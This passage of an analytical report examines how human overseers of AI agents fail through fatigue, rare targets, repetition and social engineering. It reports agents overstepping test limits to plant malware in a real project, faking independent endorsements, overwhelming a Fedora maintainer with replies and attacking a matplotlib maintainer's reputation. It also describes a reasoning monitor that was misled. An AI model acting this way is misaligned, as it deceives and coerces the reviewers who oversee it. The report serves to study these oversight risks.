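Findings about voters therefore seem most likely to apply to reviewers who work alongside an agent on questions that can't be checked quickly. They are least likely to apply where a reliable test can answer the question and the reviewer runs it.

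### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to test persuasive model-written text on overseers doing their normal jobs, with their usual tools and deadlines, on items whose correct verdict is known. The coin-toss trial used experts, but its items had no correct answers. Wen and colleagues used items with correct answers but hired people for a one-off task. Anthropic's seeded command had a clear right answer but no misleading explanation.

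In such an experiment, researchers could place harmless imitations of dangerous requests in a real review queue and randomly assign each one no explanation, the agent's ordinary explanation, or an explanation written to win approval. They would do the same with good requests, because a useful explanation should raise approval of good requests and lower approval of bad ones. They would also record whether reviewers ran the available checks, to see whether the text had changed how reviewers judged the evidence or stopped them from looking at it.

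The experiment would need about 290 harmful requests for each kind of explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 20% to 30%. If one request in a hundred were a planted harmful one, 15 reviewers handling 100 requests a day each would see about 300 harmful requests in four working weeks. Testing three kinds of explanation would take about 45 reviewers, and somewhat more in practice because the same reviewer tends to make similar mistakes.

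## Fatigue, repetition and missed errors in moderation work

A reviewer who handles 100 requests in an eight-hour day has almost five minutes for each. Many moderators judge more than 100 items an hour, which leaves them little time to check whether convincing text is true.

### Pace, targets and pay

In *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven people in London who moderated TikTok or did related safety work there. The moderators' target was first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds each. They had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed. Anyone who scored below 90% accuracy three times in a row could end up on a performance plan, which one moderator described as a way of letting people go. A trade union supported the research, which predates TikTok's mass layoffs of August 2025.

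Moderators in India typically get about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to interviews by doctoral student Tania Chatterjee described in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Altiorem's summary of that work, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, gives 7 to 12 seconds per case and 700 to 1,000 cases per shift for workers in Colombia and Kenya. These figures don't seem to fill a shift, since even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only three hours and 20 minutes. Perhaps the shortest times apply to simple cases, or the shift includes waiting and other work.

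Raters get minutes per task instead of seconds, but they have more to read. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, quotes a fact-checker on Google projects who had five minutes per task. The GlobalLogic raters who spoke to the Guardian in 2025 had 10 to 15 minutes. GlobalLogic expects its raters to be 97% accurate, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025).

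| | Pace | Accuracy target | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok moderators, London | 1,000 videos a day, later 172 an hour | Above 90% | £23,000 to £25,000 a year |
| Moderators, India | About 1,500 items a shift | – | – |
| Moderators, Colombia and Kenya | 700 to 1,000 cases a shift | – | Bonuses can make up 70% of the total |
| GlobalLogic raters, US | 5 to 15 minutes a task | 97% | From $16 an hour, or $20 with an advanced degree |

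Some people who do this kind of work earn much less. DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026) reports that data workers on online platforms earned an average of about $59 a month for 12.3 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour.

The way companies pay can discourage checking. One rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she might have five minutes to review a three-hour video, and that she would not be paid for the extra time if she took ten. At $14 an hour, taking twice the allotted time cuts her effective wage to $7. More than half of the surveyed workers with a time target said that it was often too short for accurate work. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted people with complaints, but leaving extra time unpaid clearly gives raters a reason to check less.

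Raters can't always skip a task they don't understand. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to leave specialised answers to someone with the right expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand. A rater who follows that advice may judge an astrophysics answer mainly by how clearly it is written.

Chatterjee watched moderators work over screen-sharing and saw them choose the items they could assess fastest. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. A well-rested moderator would have the same reason to choose the quicker option, so if approval is the quickest verdict, a text that gives reviewers an excuse to stop reading has an advantage even before they tire.

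Accuracy targets don't necessarily correct this, because a moderator who approves everything still scores well when violations are rare. A rater choosing between two answers can't meet a target by approving everything, but their score still depends on who decides which choice was accurate. At TikTok in London, quality analysts settled disagreements about a post, so a moderator's score partly measured how well they predicted the analyst's verdict. The score would not drop if the same confident caption misled them both.

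### Four causes of missed problems

People use "fatigue" to mean several things, which have different causes and probably different remedies. The best experiments on them mostly come from hospitals and psychology laboratories, so they show what might happen in moderation work but not how much of it actually happens.

The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency of people monitoring for rare problems to miss more of them as time passes. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. Moderation is less monotonous, since each item is different and requires a decision. Reading agent logs for hours in case something is wrong seems much closer to Mackworth's task.

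The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it can occur without fatigue. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Radiologists show the same effect. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known results to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

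Some of this may be sensible. Let p be the share of items that are bad, and let L be how many times likelier the evidence would be if the item were bad than if it were good. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, an overseer should reject an item when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a false approval)

If half the items are bad and false approvals are as harmful as false rejections, any likelihood ratio L above 1 justifies rejection. If one item in a hundred is bad, L must exceed 99, so the overseer should approve even items that look quite suspicious. The threshold returns to 1 only if a false approval is 99 times as harmful as a false rejection, which may well be true for a command that could wipe a production database. But an accuracy target counts both errors equally, so an overseer trying to meet it would still use the threshold of 99.

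As an AI agent improves, it makes fewer harmful requests, and its reviewers may become worse at spotting those that remain. Automated filtering should have the opposite effect on moderators, because it removes ordinary posts from their queue and leaves a higher share of violations. But both experiments used images, and reading an argument may be different, since the text itself can include a claim that there is nothing to find.

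*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many of them. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues published a study of 112 primary-care clinicians whose software gave them reminders about their patients. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept one. The researchers did not assign the number of reminders at random, and standard advice may be a poor fit for patients who set off many of them, so some of the dismissals were probably correct.

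There is strong evidence that moderators suffer distress and burnout, but only weak evidence about how this affects their error rates. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* compares moderators with police officers and social workers, two groups in which researchers have linked exposure to other people's suffering with trauma symptoms, depression and anxiety. One London moderator told Gebrekidan that he had become "a machine with no emotions". Someone in that state might miss more violations, but he might also work faster and more consistently than a colleague who was still shocked by what he saw.

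A 2008 study of 123 junior doctors in three US children's hospitals, by Amy Fahrenkopf and colleagues, suggests that the link between distress and errors depends on the kind of distress. Doctors with depression made about six times as many medication errors per month as those without it, but doctors with burnout made no more errors than the others. The researchers counted only 45 errors in all, and making a serious mistake could itself contribute to depression. Moderation companies could run a similar comparison cheaply, because they already score their workers' accuracy.

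Contact with colleagues may also matter. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites work by Spence and colleagues, who found less distress among moderators who talked to coworkers but no significant link between using mental health services and lower distress. In early 2025, GlobalLogic banned its raters from using the company's social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members sent a survey through them. According to Fraizer, it later forbade raters to ask each other too many questions. These restrictions remove one source of support and an easy way for raters to learn that a colleague doubted the same answer.

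### Approval fatigue

Reviewers of coding agents face a version of alert fatigue in which clicking "approve" becomes a habit. Anthropic's 97% approval rate for permission prompts, and the 93% it gave in an earlier post, could reflect this habit, but high rates are also compatible with perfect judgment. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 97% of them.

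| | Reviewer who judges perfectly | Reviewer who rejects 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 970 of 970 | About 941 of 970 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 30 | About 29 of 30 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| False approval rate | 0% | 97% |

Users are much more willing to reject plans than commands, but this doesn't settle the question either. It shows that they will refuse an agent when they disagree with it. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

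The planted command in Anthropic's study is better evidence, because everyone should have rejected it. Testers who met it early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, and those who met it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Anthropic treats this as a decline over the session, which is plausible. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

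The rise in missed errors could come from tiredness, from a habit of clicking without reading, or from seeing 50 harmless prompts in a row, which would lead anyone to expect another. A break would help with tiredness but would do little to change the expectation that every prompt is safe.

If five in six people approve a plainly dangerous command early in the session, fatigue during that session can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, or they may have thought their job was to get the code written. This also limits the effect of a misleading explanation, which can't do much to someone who wasn't going to read the command anyway but could do more damage with the minority who do.

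Real sessions offer some weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm manual approval causes. The manually approved sessions do show that serious actions get past people outside an experiment. Many users have also stopped looking at prompts altogether, since a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the permission checks switched off.

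### Repeated claims and the people who judge them

Fatigue makes an overseer less likely to notice a false claim. Seeing the same claim again and again may also make it seem true.

Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, an investigation for The Verge, described a moderation site in Phoenix where some employees had begun to adopt the fringe views they were supposed to moderate. One believed the Earth was flat, another denied the Holocaust, and a former employee no longer believed that the attacks of September 11 were terrorism. One of the London moderators, whom Gebrekidan calls Luke, similarly said that years of conspiracy videos had changed his personality and politics without his noticing.

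These anecdotes don't show that the videos were responsible. Nobody compared the moderators with similar people in other jobs. The passage that Nieman Lab (2019) quotes from Newton's article also mentions an auditor who walked around the Phoenix office promoting the idea that the Earth is flat, so a colleague may have persuaded some people there.

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested moderators for this effect, which is the tendency to judge a statement as more accurate if one has seen it before. They worked with TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to technology firms and employed several of the researchers. In the first experiment, 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts, and all had worked there for at least three months.

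Each moderator rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, half of them true and half false. After some questionnaires, the moderators rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated the repeated headlines 0.10 points higher on average than the new ones (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15), and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines. They put 48.5% of the repeated headlines on the "accurate" half of the scale, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a difference of 3.2 percentage points that the paper reports as a 7.1% increase.

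The effect of a single earlier exposure is small next to the 0.66-point difference between true and false headlines, so it would change only close decisions. But moderators may see the same false claim dozens of times, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect grew with further exposures.

The researchers then tried a remedy. Some participants rated the first 16 headlines for accuracy instead of interest, and everything else stayed the same. They tested this first on members of the public in India and the Philippines, and then on 239 other moderators. The table shows how much repetition changed the ratings of false headlines, in points on the six-point scale.

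| | First rated for interest | First rated for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public in India (997 people) | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public in the Philippines (1,184) | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators (239) | +0.09 | About −0.06 |

Asking about accuracy at the first exposure removed the effect in all three groups. The result is least certain for moderators, for whom the estimated difference between the two versions was 0.15 points (interval 0.02 to 0.28). Of the 289 moderators who started, 50 didn't finish, and the survey software didn't record which version they had seen. The result remained when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

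It is less clear whether ordinary moderation has the same effect as rating headlines for interest. The researchers thought the job might protect people because it trains them to judge what they see. But moderators decide whether a post breaks a rule, and many false posts break none. A moderator checking a video for nudity or threats has no reason to ask whether the speaker's claims about vaccines are true. An experiment in which moderators first applied real policies to the headlines would answer the question.

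*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and adjusted for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The average effect of repetition on perceived truth was 0.37 (Hedges' g), but only 0.17 for headlines. When participants judged truth at the first exposure, the effect fell to 0.10 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

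Warning participants that some statements might be false made no significant difference, whether the warning came before the first exposure or before the test. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little to counter the effect of repetition. The benefit of judging a statement's truth early also seems to disappear after about two days, so a company that relied on accuracy prompts would have to keep using them.

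The effect was larger when the second statement reworded the first without changing its meaning (0.63 compared with 0.36), though this comes from only 16 results and the difference could be chance. A language model can word the same claim in many ways, which would get past a filter that looks for copies and might still make the claim feel familiar. The repetition need not be deliberate. If a popular model repeats a misconception, its raters will see it in many answers, and so will moderators when users post them.

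### Raters whose standards move

Overseers can also change their standards without changing their beliefs. In a recent experiment, 63 researchers from six scientific departments at one institution rated research ideas on two occasions. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but each researcher also rated one human-written idea both times. Their two scores for that unchanged idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability between 0.59 and 0.74 depending on the analysis (1 is perfect agreement).

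Between the two occasions, the experimenters tuned an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the score of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points over the same period. The apparent improvement disappeared once the experimenters subtracted each person's drift.

Tiredness probably isn't the explanation, since it would not obviously make people more generous, and neither the time of day nor the order of the ideas predicted the change. The researchers also kept giving roughly the same weight to qualities such as originality and clarity. Each person re-rated only one idea, so the experiment can't show much about any individual. The same change could easily affect a developer's comparison of this month's ratings of a chatbot with last month's. If raters have become more lenient, perhaps because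 they have grown used to the model's style, the new version will seem better than it is. The developer can detect this by having the same raters score some of the old answers again.

### Twenty attempts at one approval

Even an overseer with a low false approval rate may eventually approve something harmful if there are enough attempts. If each harmful item has a chance f of approval, and the verdicts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n items passes is

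1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5% and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It takes 14 attempts to pass 50% and 45 to reach 90%. An agent that works for hours can easily make that many requests, and a spammer with a language model can make far more. (Against Anthropic's testers, one attempt would usually have been enough.)

The assumption of independence is the weak point. All but one of the examples below start from the same 5%, and in the remaining example 5% is the average over many days.

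| How the 20 verdicts are related | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| Each is independent of the others | 64% |
| The reviewer gives the same item the same verdict every time | 5% |
| The reviewer approves half of harmful items on one day in ten and none on other days, and all 20 arrive on one day | 10% |
| Each refusal halves the chance of approval next time | 10% |
| Each refusal raises the chance by one percentage point | 96% |

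A low number in the right-hand column doesn't always mean less risk, as the distracted reviewer shows. This reviewer lets nothing harmful through on nine days out of ten, but approves about ten harmful items on the tenth. The average rate of false approvals is one in every 20 attempts, the same as with independent verdicts, but the false approvals all fall on the same day. That is worse if several harmful changes can combine to do more damage than one.

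The effect of a refusal on the next attempt is probably more important. A reviewer who has just stopped an agent from deleting a database should be suspicious of its next request, which makes approval less likely. Approval becomes more likely if the agent learns from the refusal what to leave out, or if the reviewer gets tired of saying no, as a maintainer of the Linux distribution Fedora apparently did. Claude Code limits retries against its automated check by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks, but the person who then decides may have approved everything else that day.

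Sending each attempt to a different overseer doesn't guarantee independent errors, because people who work from the same guidelines at the same pace tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this for one unusual pair, a human tester and the automated check. Testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that the check also blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. So the commands that got past the software were also harder for people to catch. If the two had erred independently, about 100 of the 1,053 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The difference is modest, but it could be much larger if the person and the software had both read the same misleading explanation.

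## Social engineering of people who approve work

An agent whose request has been refused can resubmit it, invent people who support it, or make the refusal unpleasant for the reviewer. *Social engineering* means getting a person with access or authority to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them. Security glossaries often focus on tricking people into revealing information such as a password, and most of the definitions in *social engineering*, an entry from the US standards agency NIST, are of this kind. The ISO definition in SNIA's *social engineering*, an entry from a data-storage industry group, also covers manipulating people into performing actions, which would include a reviewer's approval.

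### The levers

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted techniques of influence into a few principles, several of which apply to people who approve code. *Authority* is the weight people give to a title or apparent expertise. *Social proof* is their tendency to take other people's approval as evidence. *Reciprocity* is the feeling that one owes something in return for a favour, such as months of free help. *Urgency*, which gives a reviewer a reason to decide before checking, is close to his principle of scarcity, that opportunities seem more valuable when they are less available. *Persistence*, which isn't on his list, makes each refusal take more time and patience, until approval becomes the easiest way to end the conversation.

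Social engineering can imitate evidence that a sensible reviewer would use, such as a good track record or an urgent deadline. Someone who has sent twenty good changes will probably send another good one, and some security fixes can't wait. So a reviewer can't ignore these signals and has to check whether they are genuine, which takes time. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* attributes susceptibility partly to working conditions, such as workload, unclear roles and the culture around reporting problems, and not simply to a person's intelligence or education.

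### Two years of useful work

The best-known human precedent is the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the project, was a volunteer named Lasse Collin. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public mailing lists and code records.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless change. More followed, and they seem fine in retrospect. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care for the project, and that it was "an unpaid hobby project". Another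 account, Dennis Ens, expressed sympathy and then suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. About a week later, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code directly. According to The Intercept (2024), these additions no longer needed anyone's approval. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. The developer Andres Freund found it about a month later, after it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

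Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The complaining accounts were probably fake, since the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. It is less clear how much the complaints achieved, because Collin had already suggested in May 2022, before the harshest messages, that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Collin was short of time and Jia Tan was offering competent help, so he might have shared control without any pressure.

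Closer inspection of Jia Tan's early work would not have helped Collin. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the code) and finds the rest hard to distinguish from the work of an enthusiastic volunteer. Even a reviewer with unlimited time would have approved Jia Tan's 2022 changes, and rightly. The harmful approval was the one that gave Jia Tan control, and no test of the code could have shown that it was a mistake. Insider-threat frameworks would call Collin an unwitting insider, someone with legitimate access who causes harm without intending to.

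A similar approach failed at the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. In April 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described suspicious emails sent to the foundation. The Record, a security news site, reports that none of the senders got privileged access and that the project had security policies in place. One warning sign from the alert, listed in ITPro's *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount as open source devs targeted*, is "friendly yet aggressive and persistent pursuit" of a maintainer. Collin faced that kind of pursuit largely alone, whereas the people at OpenJS could refer to an existing rule.

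Building a record as a contributor now takes much less human work. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent that opened an account on February 1, 2026 on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code and discuss changes. Within two weeks, the agent had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects. Maintainers of some well-known projects accepted its work without realising they were dealing with an AI. The agent then began sending maintainers unsolicited emails.

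TechNadu doesn't report any malicious code, and the agent had proposed barely more than one change per project. Jia Tan had spent more than a year helping one maintainer. An agent can do the same work faster and for many projects at once, but it still has to wait if a maintainer takes a year before giving anyone control. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a software security meeting stressed the importance of knowing who develops and provides software, but a long record under an invented name can't establish that.

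### Invented supporters in a government test

In July 2026, an AI agent used some of the same methods in about a day and a half. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

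By these figures, Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. So the 21% can't be used to estimate how often the model would do this if each run started afresh.

In the most serious case, the agent treated a real open-source project, a network-scanning program called myNetwork, as connected to its exercise. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had encountered in the test environment. The agent hid harmful code in a change it proposed to the project.

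Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, had been looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 companies turned him down for internships, according to Reuters (2026). He noticed the change and posted a warning that it contained malware. The agent replied from one account that the change was harmless, then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree and urge the maintainer to accept it.

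The AI agent rewrote the history of its change and claimed the harmful part was there by accident, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. A summary of its reasoning shows it timed the endorsements to look independent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the first account thanks the second for its "independent verification". The agent also emailed developers under false names.

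Demir thought he was arguing with a human. He told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help assess it, and both checks supported his accusation. The maintainer agreed and closed the request "for security reasons".

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but in the fuller accounts Demir's public warning came first. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the malware without that warning. The maintainer had the power to approve the change and made the right decision, but the evidence came from Demir, who had no role in the project. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

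Demir's check worked because the agent's replies could not alter what the code did when he ran it. Claude's opinion alone was weaker support, because the attacker was also a model from the same company. Running suspicious code is also risky. According to the diagram Willison reproduces, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of someone who tested another of its submissions. If that person had run the test on an ordinary computer, the agent could have damaged it.

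### What an endorsement is worth

The invented engineer might have swayed even a careful maintainer who was reasoning sensibly. For any new piece of evidence,

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | safe)

Suppose a maintainer thinks a stranger's change has a 10% chance of being harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a genuine independent tester endorses 90% of safe changes and 10% of harmful ones. One endorsement then multiplies the odds of harm by 1/9, lowering the probability to about 1.2%. A second endorsement multiplies the odds by 1/9 again.

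Suppose that half of the people who submit harmful changes invent as many supporters as they need, while people who submit safe changes never do. Harmful changes then get a first endorsement 55% of the time, because half get it from an invented supporter and genuine testers endorse a tenth of the rest.

| What the maintainer assumes | Chance of harm at first | After one endorsement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
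| All endorsements are genuine | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Half of harmful submitters invent supporters | 10% | 6.4% | 6.5% |

In the second case, the first endorsement is only mildly reassuring and the second adds nothing, because anyone who can invent one supporter can invent two. A maintainer who counts supporters is therefore mostly measuring the author's effort. The numbers are hypothetical, and half is surely too high for open source today. But as invented endorsements become easier to produce, a stranger's endorsement becomes weaker evidence, even for honest contributors whose supporters are real.

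An endorsement can still be informative if it includes something the maintainer can check, such as a test that fails without the change and passes with it. Who wrote the test hardly matters, as long as the maintainer reads the test and runs it safely.

### What the agent may have believed

AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, neither of which reflects how the public gets these models. In some runs, the agents had the wrong prompt and believed that no solution existed within the rules of the exercise. This can't fully explain their behavior, because in other runs they had the instructions they needed and still broke the rules. The agents had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

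The incident therefore shows what a model can do on its own initiative, but not how often an ordinary coding agent would do it. According to The Record, the earlier cases of AI deception that the evaluation organisation METR had documented were aimed at automated graders, whereas this agent tried to deceive people.

AISI can't say whether the model thought these people were real. Its reasoning sometimes suggested that it knew it was acting in the real world and sometimes that it believed it was still inside the test. The investigators also had to rely on a smaller model's summaries of that reasoning. The smaller model once wrote that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, then resumed its summary. AISI took this refusal as evidence that the main model's reasoning was deceptive.

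Anthropic (2026) assesses four other incidents, one of which involved the same model. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the model's real belief, but later decided that its own claim had been too strong.

Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing.

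If the same thing happened in AISI's test, the model's statements that it was in a simulation would be a poor guide to what it would do to people it knew were real. Anthropic hasn't shown that it did, though it said it also planned to assess AISI's transcripts. Its conclusion that Claude never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents covers only its own four cases, and AISI found both behaviours.

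METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR review AISI's own incident too, but they had not settled the scope. No such review appears to be public yet.

Anthropic also tested whether an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught the PyPI incident. According to its assessment, the monitor would have missed it because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real and so nothing could be harmed. The same kind of text might mislead human reviewers who depend on an agent's account of its work. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

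Newer models seem safer, but still not safe. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That test measured attacks on systems outside the exercise, so the improvement may not extend to deceiving a maintainer.

### Objections met with more replies

Two months before the AISI incident, an agent got a faulty change accepted, apparently by answering objections until a maintainer gave up. On May 27, 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor whose account had been behaving oddly, and copied the message to two Fedora mailing lists. He listed dozens of bug reports that the account had assigned to itself without the power to fix them, and others that it had wrongly closed.

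The most serious complaint concerned Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. Williamson wrote that the account had submitted incorrect fixes to Anaconda and answered objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". That is his interpretation, and the maintainer might have said they were persuaded.

The account's owner replied that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had nothing to do with the activity, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. The Anaconda team reversed the change, but two related changes had already been released in version 45.5. Fedora removed the account's group privileges. The motive was still unknown when the Linux news site LWN published *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, and the agent may just have been trying to get bug reports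 closed.

If the account was stolen, its history gave the agent some of the credibility that Jia Tan had to earn. Fedora's policy on AI-assisted work holds the human contributor responsible, which can't deter someone using another person's account. According to It's FOSS, Fedora developers discussed compulsory two-factor login after the XZ attack but ended up with only a recommendation for some contributors.

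Long replies give an agent an advantage regardless of their quality, because they can take much longer to check than to write. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes to check each reply and an agent needs one minute to write it. Ten rounds take more than three hours of the maintainer's time and ten minutes of the agent's. If each reply also contains a new claim, the maintainer always has another claim to check.

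Reviewers can settle this kind of dispute by asking for a demonstration instead of debating, because repeated explanations, however plausible, don't show that a change works. According to DEV Community, which relays LWN's reporting, the description promised to fix a startup failure, but the code preserved an apparently unrelated setting. Asking the contributor to reproduce the failure and show that the change fixed it would have left the work of proving the claim to the contributor.

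### Punishing a refusal

An agent can also try to make refusal personally harmful to the reviewer. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, he closed a request from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which had proposed a small speed improvement. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires human involvement in new code and had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

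The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it in the discussion. It wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" in a comment that Willison quotes. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's first account, the agent had searched his past contributions and personal information. In the post, it accused him of prejudice, suggested that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as facts.

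The attack didn't get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and too machine-specific to be worth the effort, so a reviewer judging only the code would also have rejected it.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post without his reply or the full discussion. This is the impression of the person the post attacked, but it is plausible that people who read only the agent's post would believe it. A maintainer who depends on a good reputation has reason to care about those readers, even if nothing in the post is true.

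It is unclear how much the agent did on its own. Its anonymous operator later claimed to have set it up as a social experiment, supervised it very little and never ordered the attack. The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back when necessary. Shambaugh shows on his blog, The Shamblog, that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which fits an automated agent.

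In a later post on The Shamblog, he estimates a 75% probability that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as the agent. These are informed guesses, because no one can verify the operator's story without the agent's logs. They help in judging the model but matter less to the next maintainer, who will face the same kind of post whoever was behind it.

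Shambaugh considers himself unusually well prepared. He recognised that the author was an AI, knew how such agents worked, and had time to publish a reply the same day. Another volunteer might accept a harmless-looking change to avoid the trouble, and probably nobody else would hear about it.

Maintainers of small open-source projects have particular reason to worry about poor AI submissions because they have fewer people to deal with them. In March 2026, these submissions were mostly hitting the most popular projects, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). James Ranson, who maintains a project called Trickster, told Axios that he and others were "just praying" not to be next.

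### The four cases side by side

| | Levers | What the reviewer could check | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Reciprocity, social proof, persistence | Each early change, but not who the contributor was | An outside developer found the backdoor | A tired volunteer shared control, and later changes needed no approval |
| AISI test, July 2026 | Social proof, persistence | What the code did when run in isolation | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal | AISI had open internet access and no live monitoring |
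| Fedora, May 2026 | Persistence, apparent expertise | Whether the change fixed the reported fault | The team reversed the change | A maintainer gave in, and related changes went out |
| matplotlib, February 2026 | Public attack on the reviewer's reputation | Whether the request met the project's rules | The rule, and a maintainer who stood by it | Nobody supervised the agent closely |

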